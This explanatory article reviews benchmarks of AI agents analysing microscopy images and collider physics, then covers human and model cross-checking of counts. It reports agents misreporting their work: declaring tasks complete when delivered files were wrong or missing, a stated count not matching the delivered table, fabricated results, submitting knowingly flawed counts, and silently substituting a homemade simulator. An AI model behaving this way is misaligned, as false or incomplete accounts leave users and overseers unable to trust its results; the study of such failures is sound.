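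The main comparison ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three general coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and DeepSeek Harness) and three agents made for biology (Biomni, CopilotJ and Agentic-J). Average outcome scores ranged from 0.50 for CopilotJ to 0.65 for Claude Code, and a general agent had the best score or tied for it on 14 of the 16 tasks. On three routine tasks with flat images, including a cell count, the best agents scored 0.85 to 0.96 and none scored below 0.56. The agents averaged between 0.56 and 0.77 across the eleven tasks with flat images or films, compared with between 0.34 and 0.44 on the five three-dimensional tasks. No agent scored above 0.19 on measuring how pores assemble in the nuclear envelope, or above 0.05 on counting small bright spots inside nuclei in three dimensions.

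Pan and colleagues then kept DeepSeek Harness and changed the model. The table shows some of the scores. Each is an average over three runs, except Opus 5's cell-counting score, which comes from fewer runs.

| Task | Data | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of a protein into the nucleus | flat images | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Cell counting | flat images | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Tracking bacteria | film | 0.97 | 0.32 |
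| Outlining zebrafish cells | 3D | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Outlining brain vessels | 3D | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Nuclear pore assembly | 3D film | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Bright spots in nuclei | 3D | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Opus 5 did very well on the bacteria and the zebrafish cells, so an agent can handle some tasks with a third dimension or a time axis. It gained little on the two tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Cell counting is nominally easy, but scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.83 when Pan and colleagues swapped the models behind DeepSeek Harness and Claude Code. The 21 test images contain between 0 and 141 cells, and the scoring penalises reporting cells in empty fields.

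Giving V4-Flash a specialist's detailed protocol for each task, with suggested methods and settings, hardly changed its average score over all tasks. Its score rose from 0.32 to 0.94 on the bacteria task and fell from 0.83 to 0.42 on cell counting. Some of these changes may be luck, given how much identical runs differ.

A score of 1 means agreement with the original study. Pan and colleagues assume that experts would score close to 1, but they report no human attempts. Another laboratory might define a bright spot differently and lose marks for a defensible answer. Pan and colleagues also tested every model at medium reasoning effort, and newer models have since come out.

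### Identical runs, different answers

In 40% of agent-task pairs, the best and worst scores from three identical runs differed by more than 0.2. Repeating a run accounted for six times as much of the variation in scores as switching to another agent. When Pan and colleagues kept only the best of each agent's three attempts, five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of each other, but their worst attempts differed by 0.18. The agents therefore differ mainly in how often they go wrong.

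A laboratory with new images can't choose the best of three runs, because it has no reference to score them against. Pan and colleagues tested whether it could instead recognise a good run by how the agent worked.

The process score was a poor guide to the outcome score. The correlation between them was 0.29 over 282 runs, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation and 0 none. Without the runs that scored near zero, it fell to 0.09. Agentic-J had the highest process score of the six agents (0.87) but the second-lowest outcome score (0.55).

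This might only show that the AI judge is bad at judging, so an expert cell biologist reviewed 20 runs item by item without seeing its verdicts. The expert and the judge agreed on 87% of the items that both decided, but the expert's scores predicted the outcome no better (a correlation of −0.03). Five of the 20 runs had outcome scores below 0.1, yet the expert scored their process at 0.74 to 0.82. A sample of 20 runs could miss a moderate correlation, so the AI judge's figure, from 282 runs, is more reliable.

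Part of the explanation may be that many checklist items cover presentation, such as scale bars, colour bars and figure legends, which an agent can get right even when its count is wrong. Some other items bear directly on whether the count is right, and the agents mostly failed those. The expert judged that 12 of 16 runs used no quantitative measure to choose their settings, 13 of 19 relied on preset values instead of estimating them from the images, and none of the 20 showed a comparison of different settings. On the question about preset values, the AI judge agreed with the expert only a quarter of the time. A short checklist about settings alone might predict correctness better than the full one, but Pan and colleagues didn't test that.

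Longer runs did not score better either. When an agent's three runs on a task gave different scores, the longest run scored highest in 20 of 70 cases, slightly below the one in three expected by chance. Runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for runs that scored at least 0.5.

The agent's closing message is even less useful. Across Claude Code and Codex, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, seven runs delivered files that scored below 0.1. In all seven, the agent ended by saying the work was complete.

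### Three runs that looked sound

Pan and colleagues examined three failed runs whose process scores were between 0.71 and 0.87. Two come from the bright-spot task, in which the agent has to count the spots that a cancer-related protein forms inside each nucleus. The task uses 27 three-dimensional images of cells with the normal protein and with two altered versions.

CopilotJ reported at the end of its run that it had measured 1,609 nuclei across all 27 images, but the table it delivered contained 266. The reference count is 2,062, so the reported figure was 22% low and the delivered one 87% low. The agent's final validation step had counted the rows of a different, intermediate table, and no step compared that table with the delivered file. The 266 objects were also unusually large, which suggests that the software had merged neighbouring nuclei. CopilotJ had drawn its outlines over each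 of the 27 images but did not open any of these overlays. It also ranked the proteins incorrectly by spots per nucleus. In its results, one of the altered proteins formed about twice as many spots as the normal one, but in the reference it formed fewer.

Codex did much better on the same images. It outlined the nuclei with Cellpose, estimated the background around each one, and accepted a spot if it was bright enough, had at least 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and was no larger than 14 cubic micrometres. It found 1,572 nuclei and put the three versions of the protein in the right order, and its counts per image correlated with the reference at 0.85. But it found an average of 1.2 spots per normal nucleus, compared with 36 in the reference. With these limits, Codex kept isolated droplets and discarded the dense clusters that hold most of the spots. It set the limits once and never checked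 them against the images.

In this run, Codex ranked the proteins in the right order but overstated the difference between them. It reported that one altered protein reduced the spots by about 91%, but in the reference the mean falls from 36 to 12, a reduction of 67%. Codex missed far more clusters in the normal cells, so the error did not cancel in the comparison.

The remaining failure was by DeepSeek Harness on one of the easy tasks. It spent 186 seconds writing a complete 211-line program, then ended its turn with a message that the analysis was still running and that it would "continue automatically". But the harness had already exited, and the required table never appeared. The judge read the program and gave the process a score of 0.80.

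### Predicting event counts for the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists often ask how many collisions a hypothetical new particle would have added to a published search. They simulate the particle, apply the published selection to the simulated collisions and count how many pass. *COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten such tasks for AI agents, based on four searches at CMS, one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The agent gets the paper, public simulation software and 2.5 hours. It has to return the expected number of events in each bin, a range of some measured quantity such as missing momentum. The instructions forbid copying the published counts from the paper or from public records. The papers omit details that only the CMS collaboration has, so the agent has to make sensible guesses.

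The expected count in one bin is a product of four factors:

expected count = L × σ × β × f

Here L is the size of the dataset, σ is the rate at which collisions produce the particle, β is the fraction of the particles that decay in the relevant way, and f is the fraction of simulated events that pass the selection and land in that bin. A mistake in σ multiplies every bin by the same wrong factor and doesn't change the shape of the distribution.

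Faroughy and colleagues measure the error over all bins together:

d = √( Σ (predicted − published)² / Σ published² )

If the published counts are 40, 30 and 10 and the agent predicts 30, 30 and 10, d is about 0.2. Predicting zero in every bin gives exactly 1, and so does predicting double the published count in every bin. A run passes if d is below 0.33, a deliberately lenient threshold set at the worst error on any task when a physicist worked with Claude Opus 4.7.

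Six models attempted each task three times on their own, at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 had an average error below 0.33 on three of the ten tasks and Opus 4.7 on two. Results again varied widely between runs. On one task, Opus 4.7 had an average error of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.39, a range from an excellent prediction to one little better than an empty table.

The worst result from a strong model came on a task from a search for events with photons, where Opus 4.7 had an average error of 11.3, far worse than if it had submitted zeros. When its predictions were rescaled to compare only the shape, the error was 0.04. Together these errors imply that its totals were about twelve times too high, on average, but that it spread the events almost perfectly over the bins. Faroughy and colleagues trace such errors to the production rate. Agents looked up the rate for the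 wrong process or the wrong particle mass, mixed conventions, or calculated the right rate and failed to apply it to the final histogram.

The Codex run on bright spots made a similar error, getting the pattern right but the size wrong by a large factor. Someone who checks a result by looking at a plot mainly sees the pattern.

Agents could also cheat on this test, since many of the reference values are publicly available. A second AI, Claude Opus 4.6, inspected each agent's files and an extract of its session log to check that the agent had really run the simulation behind its submitted numbers. It passed 87% of 364 runs, marked 6% as having no valid result and marked 6% as fabricated. Some fabricating agents had typed in a fallback list of numbers. Others had drawn events from an invented distribution instead of simulating them, or had used the published values after their own selection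 left no events. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced most of the fabrications. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 submitted usable results in every inspected run.

An agent can pass with numbers that don't come from its best work. In one run, Opus 4.7 found and corrected an error in its detector simulation, which treated an invisible particle as visible. The corrected simulation didn't finish in time, so the agent submitted counts from the uncorrected version.

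Faroughy and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the same tasks without the standard detector simulator. The model wrote its own rough substitute unprompted. The substitute worked about as well on several tasks but clearly worse on the ones most sensitive to the detector. The output file has the same format either way, so a user would have to read the code or the agent's notes to learn about the substitution.

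In the supervised analysis, the model also wrote most of the code, while the physicist decided the next step, checked whether results were plausible and settled questions about rates and definitions. But the supervised procedure also included comparing the result with the published yields, and the physicist judged where any discrepancy came from. The agents working alone were not allowed to use those yields. Some of the gap may therefore come from having a known answer to check against rather than from the physicist's expertise. That would still be useful to know, because a laboratory can often arrange for a known answer.

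### The case that physicists underestimate agents

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, are much more optimistic. They argue that experimental physicists underestimate current agents and that most proposed systems confine agents to steps that are too narrow. Their own system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), gives Claude Code a description of how an analysis proceeds, the conventions of the field and, for some analyses, a searchable library of earlier papers. The agent then receives a request of a few lines, such as one to measure the properties of the Z boson, and plans the analysis itself.

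They ran six analyses with Claude Opus 4.8. Five used archived data from ALEPH, a detector at the collider that CERN ran before the LHC, and one used public CMS data to look for Higgs bosons decaying to pairs of tau particles. Each took about ten hours, including waits for usage limits to reset. Nine of the results have a published counterpart. The table shows the difference between the agent's value and the published one in units of their combined uncertainty, and the last column is the agent's uncertainty divided by the published one.

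| Quantity | Published | Agent | Difference | Ratio of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.1638 ± 0.0402 | −0.6 | 13 |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | −3.4 | 2.9 |
| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 | 12 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.864 ± 0.171 | −0.7 | 21 |
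| Share of those decays giving b quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.2142 ± 0.0228 | −0.1 | 16 |
| Forward–backward asymmetry of b quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.0703 ± 0.0253 | −0.9 | 4.9 |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 | 5.2 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1064 ± 0.0198 | −0.6 | 22 |
| Higgs-to-tau signal, relative to theory | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 | 2.8 |

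Eight of the nine values are within two standard deviations of the reference. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, is 3.4 standard deviations away because the agent didn't fully correct for a selection that kept different shares of events at different beam energies.

Moreno and colleagues warn that a small difference can simply reflect a wide uncertainty. In the table, the agent's Z mass differs from the published value by eight times the published uncertainty, but passes because its own uncertainty is 13 times as wide. Only two of the agent's uncertainties are within a factor of three of the published ones, and one of those is for the value that failed. The wide uncertainties are partly due to the data, since public releases often lack the calibrations and the full sample that the original teams had. Still, most rows of the table could not have exposed an error that would matter at the original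 precision.

An agent can also match a published number more easily when it has access to that number. The agents on the ALEPH data could search earlier papers, and Moreno and colleagues wanted them to follow published methods. Moreno and colleagues believe one of the analyses, a map of how quarks radiate as they turn into jets, is the first of its kind from collisions of electrons with positrons. They offer it as a candidate for others to verify.

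#### Reviewers, red flags and a human gate

JFC splits an analysis into phases, and each phase must pass an AI review before the next starts. One reviewer sees only the request and the result, as an outside referee would. Another goes through the methodology line by line, and others look for improvements or check figures, references and page layout. An arbiter combines their verdicts and can send the work back.

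One reviewer also runs fixed checks on the numbers. Ten of these are red flags, which block the analysis automatically, and the arbiter may not downgrade them. They include:

- a negative number of events;
- an efficiency below 0 or above 1;
- a ratio of real to simulated events below 0.2 or above 5 in a control region, where physicists expect the two to match;
- a prediction above zero with no uncertainty;
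- a fit that did not converge;
- a correction in the fit that ends up more than three standard deviations from its expected value;
- a fit with a χ² per degree of freedom (a measure of misfit that should be near 1) above 5;
- a single source of uncertainty that changes the result by more than 100%.

The agents work on simulated data until late in the analysis and don't look at the real data in the region where a signal would appear, so the result can't influence their choices. They then run the whole analysis on a random 10% of that data. Next, the system stops and shows a person the draft, a checklist and the partial results. The person can approve, request changes or halt the analysis, and the agents get the remaining data only after approval. The 10% sample catches only gross problems. The most sensitive of the three event categories in the Higgs analysis has 71 events, so the sample would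 hold about seven.

The Higgs analysis shows that the checks themselves can fail. The agent wrote its own goodness-of-fit test, which gives the probability that a correct model would fit at least as badly as this one did. A coding mistake made every fit come out near 0.99. The agent eventually replaced the test with a standard one, and the final fit scored 0.065, a narrow pass. None of the listed red flags covers a fit that looks too good. The person at the gate reads a summary that includes the goodness of fit, so a faulty test could falsely reassure them too.

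The result of the same analysis changed after the data were opened. The first full fit gave a signal of 0.34 ± 1.20 times the theoretical prediction. The agent then replaced an assumed size for one background with its own measurement, which it had made earlier but not used in the fit, and the signal became 1.20 ± 1.13. Measuring a background is better than assuming it, and the two results are compatible. But the agent made this correction after seeing an unexpected result, and it moved the signal closer to the prediction, so nobody can tell whether the agent would have looked for the omission if the first fit had given 1.

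### How far the two physics studies disagree

Moreno and colleagues and Faroughy and colleagues tested rather different abilities. JFC shows that an agent can turn a short request into a complete analysis using methods that specialists recognise. Each analysis was run only once, so JFC can't show how often this works. When Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs analysis once each with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, all the results were compatible, but the uncertainties were so wide that incompatible results would have been surprising. They present the comparison only as a hint, and say Collider-Bench provides the controlled evaluation that their own demonstrations lack.

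Collider-Bench scores repeated runs against reference yields, so it can measure reliability, but on a problem where errors are harder to fix. Some mistakes can be corrected with real collision data. In the Higgs analysis, the simulation predicted too many events from top quarks, and a comparison with a control region cut that background by about 35%. No such data exist for a particle that nobody has seen, so an error in its production rate goes uncorrected into the answer. The lack of data probably accounts for some of the difference between the studies, along with JFC's reviewers and longer running time. Faroughy and colleagues' agents were seldom short of time, though, and Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stopped after about 40 minutes on average.

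In the optimistic study, Moreno and colleagues say that their agents' reports are typically indistinguishable from a junior graduate student's on cursory expert review. That is a reason for caution, because BIABench found that a sound-looking analysis is almost no evidence that the result is right. Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that a convincing analysis with a subtle error may be worse than no analysis.

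On present evidence, agents can do most of the work in a standard analysis, but a single unchecked run is not reliable enough to use as a measurement. The models in all three tests are older than the best ones available now, and better models raised the average in BIABench from 0.52 with V4-Flash to 0.65 with Opus 5 in the same harness. Even with a higher average, a user still could not tell a good run from a bad one.

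### Which checks would have caught the errors

Most of the failures above would have yielded to a cheap check, though not always one that an agent thinks to make.

| Failure | A check that would have exposed it | Known answer needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,609 nuclei announced, 266 delivered | Count the rows of the delivered file | No |
| Neighbouring nuclei merged | Open one overlay | No |
| Spots undercounted thirtyfold | Count the spots in a few nuclei by hand | Yes, a few nuclei |
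| Promise to finish, no file | Test whether the file exists | No |
| Event totals twelve times too high | Predict a published yield from the same search | Yes, one yield |
| Counts from a broken simulation | Rerun the final code from the start and compare | No |
| Goodness-of-fit test always near 0.99 | Run it on data made to disagree with the model | No, artificial data are enough |
| Z width 3.4 standard deviations off | Compare with the published width | Yes |

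Ordinary software can do several of these better than a model can. A script that counts rows and looks for missing files gives the same result every time, however persuasive the agent's closing message is. The agent should not write the script, or at least not in the same session, since CopilotJ's validation step counted the wrong table.

Errors of size are harder to catch because nothing inside the run looks odd. Codex's spot counts would have raised none of the red flags listed above, since 1.2 spots per nucleus is a possible number. Varying the limits and checking whether the count changed would have given a warning, but someone still has to look at real nuclei to know which limits are right.

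AI reviewers are most useful for catching errors that are visible in the text or code. JFC's reviewers caught a draft claiming that the data ruled out several theoretical simulations "at high significance". They traced the claim to careless treatment of correlated uncertainties, and the agent had to withdraw it. AI reviewers are weaker at judging the choice of method. In BIABench, when the expert failed an item on choosing and using tools, the AI judge passed it half the time. JFC also uses the same model as executor, reviewers and arbiter, so the reviewers may well share the executor's misconceptions.

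At the end of each project in Johanns and colleagues' system, a separate agent with read-only access grades the work against published guidelines, checking items such as software versions, scale bars and code availability. This makes the analysis easier for others to repeat, but the review doesn't address correctness, so a count that is wrong by a factor of thirty could pass.

Agents are also better at finding faults than at fixing them. Moreno and colleagues report that their agents identified most of the serious errors in their notes but often left them in place, and call this the most characteristic feature of how the agents work. The parasite workflow and the broken detector simulation follow the same pattern. A user should therefore read the limitations section of an agent's report first, and require the agent to fix or quantify each item before anyone uses the count.

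Repeating the run is an easy precaution, since a Codex run in BIABench cost $0.87 on average. But runs that agree can still share a bias. On one Collider-Bench task, GPT-5.5's three runs had an average error of 0.46 with a standard deviation of only 0.04, so each missed by about the same amount.

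## Building a checked sample and measuring the model's errors

Several runs of an agent can agree and all be wrong by the same amount, so a lab needs images with known true counts to measure a model's error. People have to produce those counts, and they make mistakes too. Carelessly chosen images can also make a poor model look accurate.

### Writing the rule and drawing the images

Building a checked sample starts with a counting rule, and gaps in the rule tend to show up only when people use it. In *Development and Validation of a Histological Method to Measure Microvessel Density*, trained observers counted small blood vessels in tumour sections, and one of them agreed poorly with the other two. The researchers spent two hours reviewing the cases where counts differed most and wrote new rules. Observers were to count every stained object, however small, unless it looked like an immune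 cell or a tumour cell, and to count connected objects as one. Three people then recounted the samples with the largest disagreements. A lab can avoid a recount by trying its rule on a few spare images first.

Next, the lab draws images at random from the data it intends to measure, because accuracy on other images is a weak guide. *Evaluation of a commercial AI-assisted cell counting software for dopaminergic neurons* (Kunugitani, Sawamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that counts the brain cells lost in Parkinson's disease. The network missed more cells when a different antibody stained them more faintly, and a network trained on mouse tissue missed more cells in marmosets. A random draw also keeps anyone from picking the images that are easiest to count.

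A plain random sample may include too few of the difficult images. If 900 of a lab's 1,000 images are sparse and 100 are crowded, a random 40 would contain about four crowded ones. The lab can instead stratify, which means sorting the images into groups and drawing from each, say 20 sparse and 20 crowded. The model's own counts are good enough for this sorting. The lab then has to weight each group's average error by the group's share of the data set. If the model undercounts by 2 cells on sparse images and 40 on crowded ones, the average undercount is 21 cells over the 40 checked images, but 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 cells over the whole data set.

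Each experimental condition needs its own group in the checked sample, because a drug that changes the number of cells may also change how they look. Images from one slide share a stain and thickness, so ten images from ten slides give more information about the model's errors than ten from one.

### Counting without the model's answer

Two people then separately mark every object in the sample without seeing the model's marks. Correcting the model's marks would be quicker, but people find it far easier to delete false marks than to notice objects the model missed.

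The two people should mark each object they count, not just report totals. In *Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer*, Veta, van Diest and colleagues (2016) compared individual objects, and they point out that earlier studies of agreement between pathologists had compared only totals. With marks, the two people need to discuss only the objects that one of them marked and the other didn't. A third person can decide the cases they can't settle. The lab should save both sets of marks before the discussion, because they hold information about what both people missed.

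The lab also has to keep the sample out of training and tuning, which includes choosing a brightness threshold or rewording a prompt. If a lab tries ten thresholds on its checked images and keeps the best one, some of that threshold's success is luck that won't carry over to new images. So the lab needs one set of checked images for choosing settings and another that it uses once, at the end, to measure the model's errors. Neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, so they belong in the same set.

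### How much people disagree

When trained people count the same thing, their counts often differ by 10 to 20%, and sometimes by much more. In *A fast and robust hepatocyte quantification algorithm including vein processing*, four experts counted liver cells in the same images. The standard deviation of their counts was on average 15% of the mean, and 20% for the rarer dividing cells. In *Advantages of an Automated Method Compared With Manual Methods*, three observers counted nerve fibres in skin. With the classical method, the counts of any two observers differed by 14 to 23%. On fluorescence images, where the fibres glow against a dark background, they differed by only 9 to 11%, so some of the disagreement came from the image.

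Observers disagree more when cells are crowded. *Estimation of Immune Cell Densities in Immune Cell Conglomerates* reports that two observers' counts of clumped immune cells differed by 5 to 41%, depending on the size of the clump. The observers could recount, but their counts still differed.

Some people label more strictly than others. In *Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells*, observers judged which of 617 candidates were tumour cells. Their totals ranged from 221 to 354, and pairs of observers agreed on 85% of the candidates on average. Two observers, with 221 and 223, were well below the rest, apparently to avoid false positives.

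Experts' outlines vary more than their counts. In *Automated detection of fluorescent cells in in‐resin fluorescence sections*, five expert microscopists outlined every fluorescent cell in the same images, and their average Dice score was only 67.7%. The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. At 67.7%, the shared area is roughly half the total area the outlines cover, so experts would only just match one another under the commonly used 50% rule.

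Readers can't judge a model's error unless the lab also reports how much people disagree on the same images. If a model's count differs from one person's by 12%, it may be within the range of other people's counts or far outside it.

### Human slips and a model's bias

Since people err this much, why should a model be held to a human count? Kunugitani and colleagues collected useful data on this question by having the network and three people count neurons in the same two mice three times, a week apart. One mouse was a control, and the other had received a treatment that kills the neurons.

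| Counter | Control mouse | Treated mouse | Control ÷ treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 261, 261, 261 | 118, 118, 118 | 2.2 |
| Expert | 248, 246, 246 | 91, 92, 91 | 2.7 |
| Non-expert 1 | 250, 249, 256 | 102, 99, 109 | 2.4 |
| Non-expert 2 | 232, 234, 250 | 96, 94, 98 | 2.5 |

The network gave the same count every time, and in both mice its count was higher than all nine human counts. Its counts also showed the smallest loss of neurons. But this comparison covers only two mice, and the gap was smaller across the whole experiment, with a ratio of 2.4 for the network and about 2.6 for the expert. Nobody knows the true number of neurons, so the expert's counts could be the wrong ones.

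A person's independent errors largely cancel over many images, but a model's constant error does not. If a person's error on each image is random and typically 10%, their total over 100 similar images will be off by about 1%. If a model reads 10% high on every image, its total will also be 10% high.

This comparison makes people look a little better than they are, because they have biases too. The two strict observers of tumour cells are an example, as are the five pathologists whose average count was well below the expert panel's. Still, different people's biases often run in different directions, so they partly cancel when several people do the counting. Running one model on everything is like having one person do all the counting without ever checking their biases. The model's advantage is that its biases stay the same as long as the type of image does, so a lab can measure them once on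 a checked sample and then correct for them.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Two careful readers can both miss the same object, and discussing their marks won't reveal it. The overlap between their marks can be used to estimate how many objects both missed. Suppose reader A finds 150 objects and reader B finds 140, with 120 in common. A found 120 of B's 140 objects, or about 86%. If A also found 86% of the objects B missed, then A's 150 objects are 86% of the total, which is 175. Together the readers found 170, so both missed about 5.

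Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, derived the formula for two people looking for misprints. Let M be the true number, p the chance that A notices any one misprint and q the same chance for B. On average A finds Mp, B finds Mq, and both find Mpq, provided that the two chances are independent. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves M:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = 150 × 140 ÷ 120 = 175

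The two readers together found 150 + 140 − 120 = 170 different objects, so about 5 escaped both.

The idea is much older than its use in proofreading. Nichols (2022), in *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, traces it to Laplace, who used it in 1786 to estimate the population of France. Ecologists adopted it to count animals by catching, marking, releasing and recapturing them, and others have applied it to several people reading the same aerial image. Physicists probably used it in the 1920s, when Geiger and Werner (1924), in *Die Zahl der von Radium ausgesandten α-Teilchen*, counted the alpha particles that radium gives off. Physicists then counted such particles by watching for flashes on a screen, and later work on visual scanning cites their paper. Physicists still use two readers. For *Projectile Fragmentation of relativistic nuclei in peripheral Collisions* (2017), two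 independent observers scanned each plate of photographic emulsion for particle tracks, and the researchers put their scanning efficiency above 99%.

The estimate is valid only if every mark counted is a real object. If A had also marked 10 pieces of debris that B ignored, A's total would be 160 and the estimate would rise to 187. The readers therefore need to agree on which marks are real before they use the formula.

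The more serious problem is Polya's assumption of independence. Suppose the field in the example holds 200 cells, but 25 are too faint for either person to see. The numbers 150, 140 and 120 don't change, so the estimate is still 175, and there is no way to tell from these counts that 25 cells are missing.

The estimate also fails when faint cells are merely harder to see. Suppose there are 100 bright cells, which each reader finds 95% of the time, and 100 faint cells, which each finds 40% of the time, and neither reader influences the other. On average, each reader finds 135 cells, and about 106 of these are the same. The estimated total is 172, which implies that both readers missed about 8 cells, but they actually missed about 36. *The hazards of optimal proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) warns about this effect in a model that assumes every misprint is equally easy to spot. In one plausible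 case it calculates, the true number of remaining errors is 22 times the estimate.

A lab can reduce the problem by applying the formula separately to bright and faint objects, which in the example would give the right answer for both groups. Objects that nobody can see still need a different method, such as a second stain or adding artificial objects to the image. The two-reader estimate is best treated as a minimum for the number of objects both people missed.

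### Two models as a check on each other

Using two AI models as the two readers costs almost nothing, but it relies on the same assumption of independence, which holds less well for models than one might hope.

Suppose a field has 200 cells, and one network finds 170 of them and another finds 160. If their misses were independent, both networks would find the same 136 cells and the formula would give exactly 200. If both networks learned from similar images and have trouble with the same pale cells, they might have 150 cells in common, and the formula would give 181. Together they would have marked 180 different cells, so the lab would conclude that about one cell was missing when 20 were.

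Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation. They asked pairs of models to judge whether claims were true. If one model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of the false claims and the other a share p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both be wrong on 0.5% of the false claims. If the better model's errors were all shared, the figure would be 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, using classifiers that read the models' internal numbers. Putting that into the formula gives about 2.2%, more than four times the rate for independent models.

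Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the same tests, pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.36, yet the share of false claims accepted by both models was 9.8%, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The models' own error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, and the share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

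Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%.

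Faulty questions may explain part of this, since every model will fail a question with a wrong answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all missed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions, and lists flawed questions and shared training data as possible reasons. All of these studies used text.

When counting, models often give a familiar object's usual number instead of the number shown. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on edited pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. The models were right on 49.5% of these pictures on average, while people were right on 97.5%. The models gave the subject's normal number 39.1% of the time. Even if their errors were independent from one picture to the next, two average models would agree on the correct answer for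 about 24% of pictures and on the same wrong answer for about 15%, so nearly two in five of their agreements would be wrong. Most of these tests ran without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on raised the accuracy of four of the models by only 3.8 points on average.

Specialist networks can also share a bias. *Can Current AI Models Count What We Mean, Not What They See?* (2025) tested networks such as CountGD and GeCo on counting one kind of object in scenes that also held a similar kind, and they tended to count both. If a lab used one of these networks to check another, their totals could agree and both be too high.

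Disagreement between two models is useful for finding images that a person should inspect, but their agreement can't replace a checked sample.

### Matching marks to objects

Once people have settled the true positions, software compares them with the model's marks. It needs a tolerance, the largest distance at which a mark still counts as being on an object. The tolerance is commonly based on the size or spacing of the objects. *K-CLUE* (2026) allows 3 micrometres, about the average radius of the nuclei it counts. It sets the limit in micrometres because a limit in pixels would be stricter for images at higher magnification. *Toward Generalizable Whole Brain Representations with High-Resolution Light-Sheet Data* (2026) measures the average radius separately for each type of cell. *NEEDL-Bench* (2026), which covers pores on conifer needles, uses 0.1 millimetres, half the smallest distance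 observed between two pores, so that no mark can be within the tolerance of two pores.

The software must also match marks to objects one to one, or a model that put five marks on one cell would earn five correct detections. When objects are close together, the order of matching can change the score. Suppose two cells lie on a line at 0 and 3.5 micrometres, the model's marks lie at 2 and 6, and the tolerance is 3. If the software matches the closest pair first, it pairs the mark at 2 with the cell at 3.5. The other mark is then 6 micrometres from the remaining cell, so the model gets one correct detection, one miss and one false mark. Matching 2 with 0 and 6 with 3.5 makes both marks correct. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the best overall set of pairs, avoids this problem.

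Cells at the border of the image also need a rule, because a model may mark a cell whose centre lies just outside the frame. *A Comparison of Deep Learning Methods for Cell Detection in Digital Cytology* (2025) discards every true nucleus within one average nucleus diameter of the edge. The lab has to discard the model's marks in the same strip, or they will count as false positives.

Any tolerance is partly arbitrary, so the comparison is worth repeating with other tolerances. Jia and colleagues rescored their tagging test with the tolerance at 0.75 and 1.5 times its normal value. The share of correct tags changed by a few percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. If a lab's completeness changes a lot with the tolerance, the model is placing its marks poorly or the objects are too crowded for this kind of matching.

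### Accuracy scores and what they leave out

Papers often condense purity and completeness into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × purity × completeness ÷ (purity + completeness)

It is high only when both are high, which makes it useful for ranking detectors, but it can be very misleading for counting. The table shows three models on a field of 200 cells, with the earlier example in the middle row.

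| Real cells marked | Debris marked | Completeness | Purity | F1 | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0 | 78% | 100% | 0.87 | 155 |
| 170 | 20 | 85% | 89% | 0.87 | 190 |
| 200 | 59 | 100% | 77% | 0.87 | 259 |

The counts range from 22% too low to 30% too high at the same F1 score. A lab that needs totals should report completeness and purity separately, along with the error in the total. *K-CLUE* similarly scores the totals separately from the matching for two types of nucleus. It counts a nucleus assigned to the wrong type as one false mark for that type and one miss for the correct type.

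Overlap scores such as Dice measure how well outlines fit, which matters if the lab wants areas or shapes. But they can be nearly perfect when the count is wrong. If a model draws one outline around two touching nuclei, and the software compares the stained area of the whole image, the overlap is almost complete even though the model counts one nucleus instead of two.

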